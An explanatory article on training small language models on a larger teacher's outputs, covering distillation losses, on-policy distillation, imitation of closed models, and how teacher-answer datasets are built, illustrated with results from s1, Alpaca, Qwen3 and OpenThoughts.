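# Training small language models on a stronger model's answers: epochs, choice and mixing of teachers, and how much the student gains

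## What it means to train a small model on a larger model's answers

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text continues. Developers often improve a small model by training it on text that a larger one has written. The larger model, the teacher, answers a set of prompts, and the smaller model, the student, trains on those answers until its own are similar. Much of the method's appeal is that a university lab can afford it. Most of the research is about how much of the teacher's ability the student acquires along with the wording.

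*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, January 2025) is an example of this kind of training. The researchers collected hard questions, including a brain-teaser of the kind that trading firms use in job interviews. Alice and Bob each flip a coin until it comes up heads. If Bob needed more flips than Alice, how many flips did Alice make on average? The researchers sent the question to Google's Gemini Flash Thinking, which reasons at length before it answers. Gemini summed a series and got 4/3, then checked one step with a symmetry argument and began a second approach based on the possible outcomes of the first two flips. This long working, including the checks and changes of approach, is called a reasoning trace. The question, the trace and the final answer made one training example, and the researchers made 1,000 of these examples.

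The student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with 32 billion weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each point in Gemini's text, the student assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts the weights to make the token Gemini wrote more probable. Training does this only for the tokens of the trace and the answer, not those of the question. The student went through the whole set five times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. Training adjusted the weights 315 times, using 16 examples each time, and took 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 chips. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics contest for American high-school students, the student solved 8 before training and 15 afterwards, while Gemini solved 18.

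Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on comparatively little new data. It is called supervised fine-tuning when the data are prompts paired with written answers for the model to reproduce. Alibaba had already tuned the Qwen student to follow instructions. Other developers start from a base model, which has only been pretrained on general text, so it continues whatever text it gets and has had no practice in answering. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) gave instructions to the base version of OpenAI's GPT-3, which mostly produced irrelevant, repetitive text and ran on without stopping. A student that starts as a base model can therefore make large, easy gains with any teacher.

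### Three meanings of distillation

Researchers call this kind of training distillation, but they use the word for at least three techniques, which differ in how much access the student's developer has to the teacher.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, trained small classifiers to match the probabilities of large ones. Given a photograph of a BMW, a good classifier puts nearly all its probability on the right label. It also gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability and "carrot" a far tinier one, and those ratios hold information about what resembles what that a bare label lacks. The trouble is that such small numbers hardly affect training. Hinton and his co-authors therefore flattened the teacher's probabilities with a temperature T:

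$$q_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here z_i is the network's raw score for class i and q_i is the resulting probability. T = 1 gives the usual conversion, and a higher T makes the small probabilities large enough to affect the student's training. In a test on handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors and a smaller one, trained in the ordinary way, made 146. The small network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large one's probabilities at a temperature of 20. In another experiment, a student trained without any images of 3s still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test after the experimenters corrected a single number in it.

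A language model produces a long string of choices where a classifier makes one, and Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out what follows for machine translation. One option is to repeat Hinton's procedure at every word. They wanted the student to match the teacher on whole sentences, but the number of possible sentences is far too large to sum over. So they replaced the teacher's full distribution with one sentence, the best translation that a search through its likeliest outputs could find. The recipe has three steps:

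1. Train the teacher.
2. Run it over the source sentences in the training set and keep its translations.
3. Train the student on these translations in the ordinary way, as if people had written them.

An 84-million-parameter student trained on human English-to-German translations scored 14.7 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, when it chose the most probable word at each step. Training it to match the teacher's word-by-word probabilities raised the score to 15.4, while training it on the teacher's translations raised it to 18.9. The 221-million-parameter teacher scored 19.5, but it needed a slower search, and the student ran about ten times as fast. Kim and Rush suspected that a small model does better when it uses its limited capacity only for the teacher's most likely output. Consistent with this, the student trained on the teacher's translations gave its top translation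 16.9% of the total probability on average, compared with 0.9% for a student trained without them.

Training on finished text requires neither the teacher's probabilities nor a copy of the teacher, so developers can use it to copy commercial models. A company such as OpenAI sells access through an API, a connection over which customers send prompts and receive text, but hides the weights, the training data and usually the token probabilities. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) calls training on such text model imitation. It works the same way as Kim and Rush's last step, but the imitator does not know what the teacher trained on, and the student usually starts from a weaker base model than the one behind the API. The paper also distinguishes broad imitation, which tries to copy the teacher across every kind of request, from task-specific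 imitation, which copies it on one job such as answering questions about Wikipedia entries.

The Gemini run was imitation in this sense, but other teachers are open. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its reasoning model R1, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on 800,000 samples that R1 generated. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) lists Qwen students of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and a Llama student of 8 billion. Although DeepSeek had access to R1's probabilities, it trained the students on R1's generated text. Most of the experiments discussed below imitate a closed model from its text; the others use an open teacher and sequence-level distillation, as DeepSeek did.

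### From Self-Instruct to Vicuna

Researchers worked out how to train general-purpose assistants this way in about four months. In December 2022 instruction data mostly came from people, who were expensive and tended to write the same familiar research tasks. Wang and colleagues wrote only 175 tasks by hand. They showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, had it add new ones to the list, and then had it write the answers. After filtering they had about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 worked examples, for around $600 in API fees, and fine-tuning GPT-3 on these cost another $338. Although GPT-3 was both teacher and student, its score for overlap with reference answers on a large set of unfamiliar tasks rose from 6.8 to 39.9. GPT-3 can hardly have gained new knowledge from its own output, so most of the improvement probably came from learning to answer at all. When the researchers had a stronger OpenAI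 model rewrite the answers, GPT-3 trained on the new version did 10% better in human ratings.

In March 2023, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) applied a simplified version of the procedure with a separate teacher and a much smaller student. The teacher, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, wrote 52,000 examples for less than $500. The student was LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta with 7 billion parameters, and training it took three hours on eight chips and cost less than $100. Five of the researchers compared the two models' answers without knowing which model had written them, and preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the teacher's 89 times. Later that month, *Vicuna* (LMSYS, 2023) avoided API fees by using about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. The team trained the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on them in a day, for about $300, and claimed more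 than 90% of ChatGPT's quality on a test they called non-scientific.

These sums explain much of the interest. The teacher replaces paid human writers, who would have to invent thousands of varied tasks and know how to solve them. The finished student is cheaper and faster to run than the teacher, and its owner can change it freely. Gudibande and colleagues pointed out that a company can also use an imitation model to compete with the service it copied. OpenAI's terms of use already prohibited this when Alpaca was released.

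### The tests, and how to measure a gain

The same six tests turn up in much of this research:

- **MMLU** has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from law to physics. With four options each, guessing earns 25%.
- **Natural Questions** has short factual questions that people typed into Google, such as the name of the bird in *The Lion King* (Zazu).
- **GSM8K** has grade-school arithmetic word problems that take several steps.
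- **MATH** has problems from mathematics competitions. Many researchers use a fixed sample of 500, called MATH500.
- **AIME** is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, the contest in the Gemini run. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. There are 30 problems a year, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.
- **GPQA** has PhD-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Its Diamond subset has 198 of them, and experts with doctorates in the right field scored 69.7%.

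A student's score after training is a poor guide to what the training did, because much of the score may have been there already. After the Gemini run the student had 92.6% on MATH500 and 50.0% on AIME, and the first figure looks like the bigger success. But it had started at 84.0% on MATH500 and 26.7% on AIME, so training added 8.6 points on one test and 23.3 on the other. The size of the gain also depends on how far ahead the teacher was. A better measure is the gap closed:

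$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{student after} - \text{student before}}{\text{teacher} - \text{student before}}$$

A student's gain can be measured as the share of the gap to its teacher that it closes. If a teacher scores 70 on a test, a student that goes from 40 to 55 closes half the gap (15 of 30 points), while one that goes from 60 to 62 closes a fifth (2 of 10). The second student is the better model, but it gained much less from its teacher. The idea is about as old as distillation. Hinton and colleagues reported that a single speech-recognition network kept more than 80% of the improvement that came from averaging ten networks.

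In the Gemini run, the student started ten problems behind its teacher on AIME and gained seven, closing 70% of the gap. Muennighoff and colleagues could also extend the trained student's reasoning by adding the word "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. This raised its score to 17 problems, which would put the gap closed at 90%, but the extra two problems come from how they ran the student, not from Gemini's answers. The gap closed on MATH500 can't be calculated because errors from Google's API kept them from scoring the teacher.

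The measure goes negative when training makes the student worse and passes 100% when the student overtakes the teacher, but both results are easy enough to interpret. A narrow gap between student and teacher is a bigger problem. If the teacher solves only ten more AIME problems than the student, one lucky answer moves the result by ten percentage points. Muennighoff and colleagues found that scores could shift noticeably between runs of the same model, even when they fixed the random seed and always took the most probable token.

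## What the training objective rewards and where it leaves the student unprepared

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), as in the Gemini run, only the tokens of the teacher's answer count, and the software masks, or ignores, those of the prompt. At each position in the answer, the software looks up the probability that the student gave to the token the teacher actually wrote. The loss, which is the number that training tries to lower, is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

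$$L_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{\ell} \log \pi_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here x is the prompt, y_t is the t-th of the answer's ℓ tokens, y_{<t} is the tokens before it, and π_S is the student's probability. *SODA* (2026) calls this the standard way to train on the output of closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude.

Suppose a teacher's answer has three tokens, and the student gives them probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. The loss is 0.11 + 0.69 + 2.30 = 3.10, and about three quarters of it comes from the last token. Training then adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss. The upward push on each teacher token's raw score is one minus the token's probability, which gives 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Training therefore changes the student most where it gave the teacher's token a low probability, and very little where it would have written the same thing as the teacher.

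During training, the student always predicts the next token of the teacher's text, even if its own answer would have diverged ten tokens earlier.

### How sampled answers stand in for the teacher's probabilities

The loss contains no teacher probabilities, only the tokens that the teacher happened to write. But if the teacher samples many answers to the same prompt, the average loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\big[-\log \pi_S(y\mid x)\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\big[-\log p_T(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{entropy of the teacher}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_T}\left[\log\frac{p_T(y\mid x)}{\pi_S(y\mid x)}\right]}_{\mathrm{KL}(p_T\,\|\,\pi_S)}$$

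where p_T is the teacher's probability. The right-hand side only adds and subtracts log p_T. The entropy measures how much the teacher's answers vary, and training the student can't change that. The other term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from teacher to student, which is zero when the two give every answer the same probability and positive otherwise. So lowering the average loss lowers the divergence, and the student that minimises one minimises the other.

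The student approaches the teacher's distribution only when the answers are random, unfiltered samples from it. Kim and Rush trained on the teacher's most likely translation, and many developers discard wrong answers, so their students approach an altered version of the distribution.

It also takes many samples. Suppose the teacher's solution has just reached x = 4, and only three tokens could plausibly come next. The table shows how training changes the student's scores if the teacher wrote "Therefore", and how they would change if training used all three of the teacher's probabilities.

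| Next token | Teacher | Student | Push from one sampled answer | Push from full probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therefore | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Check | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |
| Wait | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.3 |

The teacher is three times as likely as the student to write "Check", but training on the sampled answer pushes "Check" down. It also pushes "Therefore" up five times as hard as it should. Over many samples in the proportions 6 : 3 : 1, the pushes average out to exactly those in the last column. But long answers almost never share the same beginning, so the student usually sees only one sample at each point and has to average over similar passages instead.

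An experiment in *On-Policy Distillation* (Thinking Machines Lab, October 2025) suggests that this noise can do harm. Qwen3-32B answered a set of prompts and was then fine-tuned on its own answers. The divergence between student and teacher was zero at the start, so on average training should have changed nothing. But at every practical learning rate, the model got worse at following instructions. A possible explanation is that each batch of answers differs slightly from the model's true probabilities, so the first updates change the model, and it then trains on the answers of a slightly different model.

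### A student too small to match its teacher

A small student may be unable to reproduce the teacher's distribution even with unlimited samples, and then it matters which mistakes the loss penalizes most. The divergence from teacher to student is very large when the teacher produces text to which the student assigns almost no probability. It penalizes the student much less for producing text the teacher never would.

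Suppose a teacher gives three tokens probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and a student can either put 0.98 on the first token and 0.01 on each of the others, or give each token a third. The divergence from teacher to student, called forward KL, is 1.57 for the first option and 0.36 for the second. Training minimises forward KL, so the student learns the even spread and writes the third token a third of the time, although the teacher almost never does. The divergence in the other direction, called reverse KL or KL(π_S‖p_T), is 0.62 for the first option and 0.91 for the second, so a student trained to minimise it would write the first token almost every time.

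Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, warn that forward KL can produce invented facts and poor text for this reason, especially when the student is much smaller than the teacher. Reverse KL avoids this but produces less varied answers. They found that the best choice depended on the task.

### Compounding errors

The other weakness is that the loss measures the student only on text the teacher wrote, while in use the student continues its own text. If it makes an algebra mistake the teacher would never make, it has to continue from text unlike anything in its training set, which makes another mistake more likely. Thinking Machines compare this to learning chess by watching a grandmaster, whose moves come in positions a beginner rarely reaches. Zhu, Wang and Shen (2026), in *Failure Profiling and Reachable Trajectory Selection for Reasoning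 Distillation*, make the same criticism of training on reasoning traces, where each step depends on all the earlier ones.

Robotics researchers know this kind of training as behaviour cloning. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound on how badly it can go. Let T be the number of steps and J the total expected cost of a run, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses differently from the expert, measured in situations that the expert reached. Then

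$$J(\text{student}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The square appears because a first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, and in the worst case every step after it goes wrong too.

If a student departs from its teacher once in 10,000 tokens, isolated mistakes would add up to 500 × 0.0001 = 0.05 per 500-token answer. The bound allows 500² × 0.0001 = 25, and the actual number can come fairly close to that. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) quotes a formula from Kääriäinen for a sequence in which one wrong output makes the following ones wrong until another error cancels it. With these numbers, the formula gives about 12 mistakes, roughly half the bound. For a 10,000-token answer, the bound reaches 10,000, which is one mistake per token, so it no longer limits the number of mistakes.

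This bound is too pessimistic to serve as a forecast for language models. It treats every departure from the expert as potentially disastrous, but a sentence can usually continue in several acceptable ways, and a reasoning trace includes checks that may catch a slip. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) also shows that the quadratic growth comes partly from the older analysis. The paper assumes an expert that always acts the same way in the same situation, and a learner that trains with the logarithmic loss, uses the same weights at every step and can represent the expert exactly. Under these assumptions, for a fixed class of learners, the gap between the expert's reward and the learner's grows only in proportion to the length. If the total reward has a fixed ceiling, as when a grader marks only the final answer, the gap doesn't grow with length at all.

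For experts that choose at random, as language models usually do, they found that quadratic growth is still unavoidable in the worst case. A small student may also be unable to represent its large teacher. In their own text-generation tests, performance was largely independent of length, with some exceptions. The theory therefore doesn't settle how much compounding errors hurt a real student, and experiments that try to remove those errors provide better evidence.

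### On-policy distillation

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger. The learner acts, the expert gives the action it would have taken in each situation the learner reached, and the learner retrains on all the examples collected so far. If ε now measures disagreement with the expert in the situations the learner reaches, the extra cost over T steps is at most uTε, where u is the most that one wrong step can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. When the cost counts disagreements, u is at most 1, and an ε of 0.0001 over 500 tokens gives 0.05 again.

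On-policy distillation applies this idea to language models. "On-policy" means that the training text comes from the model in training. Thinking Machines' version goes as follows:

1. The student writes an answer to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the answer and returns the probability that it would have given to each token.
3. The software subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from that of the student's.
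4. Training makes tokens with a high difference less likely and tokens with a negative difference more likely.

The loss is

$$L_{\text{OPD}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_S}\sum_{t}\Big[\log \pi_S(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}) - \log p_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

which on average equals the reverse KL. In the table above, a student that writes "Wait" gets a penalty of log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39, while "Check" comes out at −1.10, which is a reward.

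One of Thinking Machines' examples is a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The student, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, treated it as arithmetic and did not account for the ice melting. The teacher, with 235 billion parameters, gave the highest penalties to the tokens that began each wrong step in the reasoning. The wrong final answer got almost no penalty because it followed from what came before.

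Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own attempts, by making successful ones more likely, but it typically gives one score for the whole attempt, so the student learns that an answer was wrong but not where it went wrong. On-policy distillation gives a score for every token. It also takes fairly little compute, because the large model only processes the text in a single pass, while the small model does the slow work of generating it.

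Step 2 often can't be done with a closed model, because its API usually doesn't return even the one probability per token that this version needs. A saved set of the teacher's answers doesn't help, since it doesn't score what the student wrote. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) adds that token-level distillation needs a tokenizer common to both models, since the teacher can't score the student's tokens if it splits text differently.

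Two methods get around this. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) trains another model to tell the teacher's answers from the student's, and rewards the student for answers that could pass as the teacher's. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary SFT, but show the teacher the student's failed attempts and ask for several corrections. They keep the correct one whose first few sentences the student is most likely to write. Both methods use a less direct signal than the teacher's token scores, so the experiments below, which use open teachers, mostly don't apply to someone copying a commercial model.

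### Scores and costs

Agarwal and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 as Generalized Knowledge Distillation (GKD), which lets the developer choose the divergence and the share of training text that the student writes. The teacher was a 3-billion-parameter version of Google's T5, and the students had 77 to 800 million parameters, so all the models were very small by current standards. Averaged over the students, the gains from on-policy training were 2.1 times those from older distillation methods on summarising, 1.7 times on translation and 1.9 times on arithmetic. The smallest student did better with on-policy training on 5% of the news articles, without human summaries, than with older distillation on the full set with summaries. The improvement on general instruction following was much smaller, at 2 points on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, and 1 point on MMLU.

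The method spread after Alibaba used it for the smaller models in its Qwen3 family. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares it with reinforcement learning, both starting from a student already trained on teachers' output:

| Further training | GPU hours | GPQA Diamond | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | not reported | 55.6% | 55.0% |
| On-policy distillation | 1,800 | 63.3% | 74.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 17,920 | 61.3% | 67.6% |

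In the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, on-policy distillation raised the student's AIME score by 19.4 points, compared with 12.6 for reinforcement learning, and took about a tenth of the computing time. It also raised pass@64, the share of problems that the student solves in at least one of 64 attempts, so the student had not just become more consistent on problems it could already solve. According to *Unmasking On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the developers of MiMo and GLM-5 had also adopted the method by 2026. That study found the teacher's guidance more reliable on the student's wrong answers than on its right ones.

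To reproduce Alibaba's result, Thinking Machines first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on answers to 400,000 prompts, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation, using some 77,000 prompts, then raised its score to 70%. They estimated that ordinary SFT would have needed around 2 million prompts to reach 70%. On that estimate, on-policy distillation used a ninth as much computation if the teacher's answers already existed, and a thirtieth if they still had to be generated.

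These ratios are less certain than they look. The 2 million figure is extrapolated from a trend, not measured in a training run. The actual run used Qwen3-8B as the teacher, which is the same size as the student, because it worked slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter model whose compute went into the calculation. The experiment is good evidence that the student can learn from a finished model with little compute, but weaker evidence about learning from a much larger one.

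In a cleaner comparison that needs no extrapolation, Thinking Machines trained Qwen3-8B-Base with reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher for the original base model. The student matched the teacher's AIME score in under 10 steps, with 50 to 100 times less computation than reinforcement learning. Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes to searching for an approach that works, and the student can skip that search because the teacher has already found one.

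They also used on-policy distillation to recover an ability that further training had weakened. Training Qwen3-8B on a mixture of company documents and chat raised its score on questions about the company from 18% to 36%, but lowered its score for following instructions from 85% to 79%. On-policy distillation with the original Qwen3-8B as teacher then raised the instruction-following score to 83% and the company score to 41%.

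### Stronger teachers that taught nothing

*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Li, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) found that on-policy distillation can also fail completely. The student was the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's answers. One teacher was the 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had made in the same way. The other, JustRL, was a copy of the student that other researchers had improved with reinforcement learning. The student gained nothing from the 7-billion model, even though that model was slightly better than JustRL at contest mathematics. With JustRL as teacher, the student closed more than 80% of the gap between them.

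They then made JustRL the student and the 7-billion-parameter model its teacher. JustRL fell back to about its level before reinforcement learning, even though the teacher scored higher than it did. The original 1.5-billion-parameter model, a much weaker teacher, had almost exactly the same effect. DeepSeek's two models therefore give a student nearly the same token-by-token guidance, despite the larger one's better score. Li and colleagues conclude that a teacher needs to have learned something that the student's training did not contain.

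On-policy distillation also works better when the student and teacher already write alike. Li and colleagues gave a 1.7-billion-parameter base model two 4-billion-parameter teachers with broadly similar scores. The student improved more with the teacher whose most likely tokens overlapped more with its own at the start. A poorly matched teacher became much more useful after they fine-tuned the student on 200,000 of that teacher's answers. Agarwal's team, Alibaba and Thinking Machines also began with supervised training, so in practice on-policy distillation follows ordinary imitation rather than replacing it.

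It is still unclear why the 7-billion-parameter model failed. Its scores distinguished the student's correct answers from incorrect ones about as well as JustRL's did. Li and colleagues suspect that its pushes on different tokens partly cancel out, but they have not tested this directly. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) rules out the simplest explanation, that the better teacher knows more of the answers. Teachers with extra reinforcement learning helped even when the training set held only problems they got wrong, while teachers trained with the same recipe as the student didn't help even on problems they always got right. *Demystifying On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports a similar case, in which a 1.7-billion-parameter student ended up better with a teacher of its own size than with a stronger 4-billion-parameter one, although both teachers had been through reinforcement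 learning.

On-policy distillation avoids training the student on unfamiliar text, but the teacher has to judge text that it would never have written, and it gets worse at this as the student's text gets longer. Li and colleagues had the student begin a solution and the teacher finish it. When the teacher took over after 1,000 tokens, its accuracy was 37 percentage points higher than the student's. After 16,000 tokens, it was 2 points higher. Training worked best when answers were limited to a maximum of 3,000 to 7,000 tokens, and it became unstable at 10,000 or more. This is a serious limit for reasoning models, whose traces can be very long.

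### When plain fine-tuning is enough

Most of these gains are in mathematics. For general assistants, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Knowledge Distillation in Post-Training*, compared SFT with GKD on between 10,000 and 939,000 examples from Tulu 3, a public set of instructions and answers. The teacher was Llama 3.1 70B, which they had fine-tuned on the same examples. Half of GKD's training text came from the student. The scores are averages over five tests of reasoning, science and instruction following:

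| Student | SFT, 10,000 examples | GKD, 10,000 examples | SFT, 939,000 examples | GKD, 939,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 17.4 | 18.0 | 28.6 | 29.5 |
| Llama 3B | 26.9 | 29.3 | 40.7 | 40.8 |
| Llama 8B | 42.6 | 44.7 | 51.6 | 51.5 |

The largest advantage at 10,000 examples is 2.4 points, though the paper's text gives a figure of up to 5. Even 2.4 probably overstates GKD's benefit, because its students had already had SFT on the same data and so got more training in total. With the full set, the advantage disappears for the two larger students. The teacher scored 66.4, so the 8-billion-parameter student still had plenty of room to improve, but apparently it couldn't do so by learning from a teacher with the same training data. When Liu and colleagues switched to Llama 3.3 70B Instruct as the teacher, which Meta had trained on far more varied data, the student's average rose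 by about 4 points. This is consistent with the Tsinghua result, which used different models and tasks.

Adding more questions helped far more than using a better loss. On a school science test with about 1,100 training questions, the 1-billion-parameter student scored 26.7% after SFT and 38.1% after GKD. Liu and colleagues then used a 70-billion-parameter Llama to write 100,000 more questions, which the teacher answered. After SFT on these answers, followed by GKD on the original questions, the same student scored 70.3%.

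## How the training set of teacher answers is built

Most developers put their effort into the training set, which they build in about five steps:

1. Collect prompts.
2. Have the teacher answer each prompt, once or several times.
3. Discard prompts that look too easy and answers that look wrong.
4. Remove anything that also appears in the tests.
5. Train the student on the rest.

Until 2025 developers made many of these choices by intuition, because every comparison requires new teacher answers and another training run.

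### Where the prompts come from

A developer can have a model write the prompts, as Self-Instruct and Alpaca did. This costs little and the supply is almost unlimited, but models tend to repeat themselves, and the questions they invent come without reliable answers. ShareGPT, which Vicuna's developers used, contains real user requests with ChatGPT's answers. But users post the conversations they find interesting, so the mix may differ a lot from everyday use, and many requests have no single correct answer. Forums, textbooks and competitions supply harder questions, often with known answers, but there are fewer of them and some also appear in the tests.

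For Orca (2023), researchers at Microsoft took questions from existing collections and sent each one to the teacher with one of 16 system messages, which come before the user's prompt. Some were instructions to think step by step and justify the answer, others to explain as if to a five-year-old. The student therefore trained on the reasons for an answer as well as the answer. Orca and Vicuna were both 13-billion-parameter LLaMA models, and Orca scored more than twice as high on BBH. But Orca trained on millions of answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4, so the comparison doesn't show how much the explanations contributed. Such instructions are now largely unnecessary with reasoning models, which write out their working without being asked.

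### The OpenThoughts experiments

Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025), in *Data Recipes for Reasoning Models*, ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments for OpenThoughts, a project that builds public training sets for reasoning models. In each experiment, they changed one step of the process, produced 31,600 examples and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They kept the option that gave the student the highest average score on eight tests of mathematics, programming and science, then moved on to the next step. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the answers until the last step, when they switched to Alibaba's QwQ-32B.

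The experiments compared 62 sources of questions: 27 for programming, 21 for mathematics and 14 for science. R1 wrote a new answer to every question, even where a solution already existed, so only the questions differed between sources. Students trained on the best programming source scored an average of 38.8, while those trained on the worst, a set of requests for database queries, scored 21.6.

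Whether people or a model wrote the questions mattered much less. On the mathematics tests, the student scored 58.8 with a set of model-written questions and 58.5 with NuminaMath, a collection of human-written problems. The best science questions were ones a model had extracted from organic chemistry textbooks. Scores could differ widely even between two parts of the same forum network, StackExchange. The student scored 25.3 on the programming tests when trained on its code golf puzzles, in which people compete to write the shortest program, and 13.5 when trained on its code reviews.

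Students seem to improve more when trained on harder questions. For mathematics, Guha and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini answer every question and kept the questions with the longest answers, which raised the average score from 35.2 with random selection to 41.9. For programming, they had GPT-4o-mini rate the difficulty and kept the hardest questions, which raised the average score from 39.7 to 43.0.

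The programming result is weaker than it looks, because random selection scored slightly higher on the programming tests (28.6 against 27.7) and the whole gain came from mathematics and science. In another experiment, such gains disappeared once the student also trained on the other subject. Students trained on two different sets of programming questions scored 47.3% and 36.7% on GPQA Diamond, but both scored 52.7% after the researchers added the same science questions to each set. Because the researchers chose options by their overall average, they probably selected partly for advantages that disappeared in the final mixture.

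### Few sources or many, few questions or many

To find out whether variety helps, they took the best source, or the best two, four, eight or sixteen, and drew equally from each. The scores are averages over all eight tests:

| Number of sources | Programming questions | Mathematics questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | 37.6 | 33.6 |
| 2 | 41.3 | 34.3 | 33.7 |
| 4 | 38.6 | 34.7 | 32.2 |
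| 8 | 37.0 | 35.8 | 31.1 |
| 16 | 36.4 | 33.8 | 30.8 |

Using one or two sources of questions worked best in every subject. Sources were added in order from best to worst, so the result shows that variety doesn't make up for weaker questions. The experiment didn't test the effect of mixing equally good sources.

OpenThoughts also compared one, four and sixteen answers per question. The set stayed at 31,600 examples, so with sixteen answers per question it had only about 2,000 different questions. With duplicate questions removed, the average for science was 36.2 with sixteen answers and 35.0 with one. In mathematics, one answer did better than sixteen, 41.7 against 40.1, although the paper's text ranks four answers first. The differences are small and go both ways, so another answer to an old question seems to help about as much as an answer to a new one. This is useful when good questions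 are scarce, and the final OpenThoughts set has sixteen answers to each question.

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) built two training sets. They sampled 128 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems for one set and four answers to each of 16,000 problems for the other, then kept only the correct answers. Four student models did almost equally well when trained on either set.

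### Checking the answers

Most developers discard answers that fail a check, and OpenThoughts did so at first. To test the practice, Guha and colleagues generated 63,200 answers, applied a filter and trained a student on 31,600 of those that passed. For mathematics questions, a student trained on answers that a GPT model had judged correct averaged 40.0, compared with 41.6 for one trained on a random half and 41.9 for one trained on all 63,200. Some filters did better for programming and science, but none beat keeping every answer by enough to justify the smaller set.

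That result may hold only for small students. Retraining two earlier models without the check raised the 7-billion-parameter student's average from 41.9 to 45.0 but lowered the 32-billion-parameter student's from 64.5 to 62.1. Checking also favours questions whose answers software can compare. Mathematical proofs are hard to check this way, yet removing them from the training set lowered the smaller student's average from 41.9 to 39.4.

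### Removing test questions

A student that has trained on a test question may remember the answer, and on a test as short as AIME even one leaked problem matters. OpenThoughts discards a training question if it shares 13 consecutive tokens with a test question, or if the two texts reach 75 on this measure of similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = 100 \times \frac{\text{LCS}(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)}$$

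LCS is the length of the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed, and the denominator is the length of the longer text. The researchers tried the rule on 3,092 test questions, some of them reworded or reformatted, and 3,000 unrelated questions. It missed 12 of the test questions and discarded 1.4% of the unrelated ones. Both criteria depend on shared wording, so a problem retold in entirely new words could still get through. As a further precaution, the researchers left four tests, including AIME 2025, out of all their comparisons and used them only at the end.

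### Four generations of models

The final set has 1.2 million examples: 850,000 in mathematics, 250,000 in programming and 100,000 in science. With sixteen answers per question, it covers about 75,000 questions. The table compares the student trained on this set with the project's earlier models and with the student before any of this training. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

| Model | Examples | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
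|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student before training | none | 15.0% | 8.0% | 24.6% | 36.2% |
| Bespoke-Stratos-7B | 17,000 | 14.3% | 12.7% | 31.8% | 27.4% |
| OpenThinker-7B | 114,000 | 29.3% | 25.3% | 44.1% | 38.8% |
| OpenThinker2-7B | 1 million | 60.7% | 38.7% | 47.0% | 56.3% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 1.2 million | 69.0% | 53.3% | 53.7% | 64.5% |

These gains are very large, but the table doesn't isolate the effect of more data, because the questions changed along with the number of examples from each generation to the next. The last generation also had a different teacher.

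Another of the project's experiments partly separates the effect of the recipe from that of the training set's size. The researchers trained the same student on only 100,000 examples from the final set, slightly fewer than OpenThinker-7B had. The student scored 54.3% on AIME 2024, 25 points more than OpenThinker-7B. That difference must come from the questions, the teacher and the rest of the recipe. Going from 100,000 examples to 1.2 million added another 15 points. On LiveCodeBench, the better recipe added only 5 points, while the larger set added 21.

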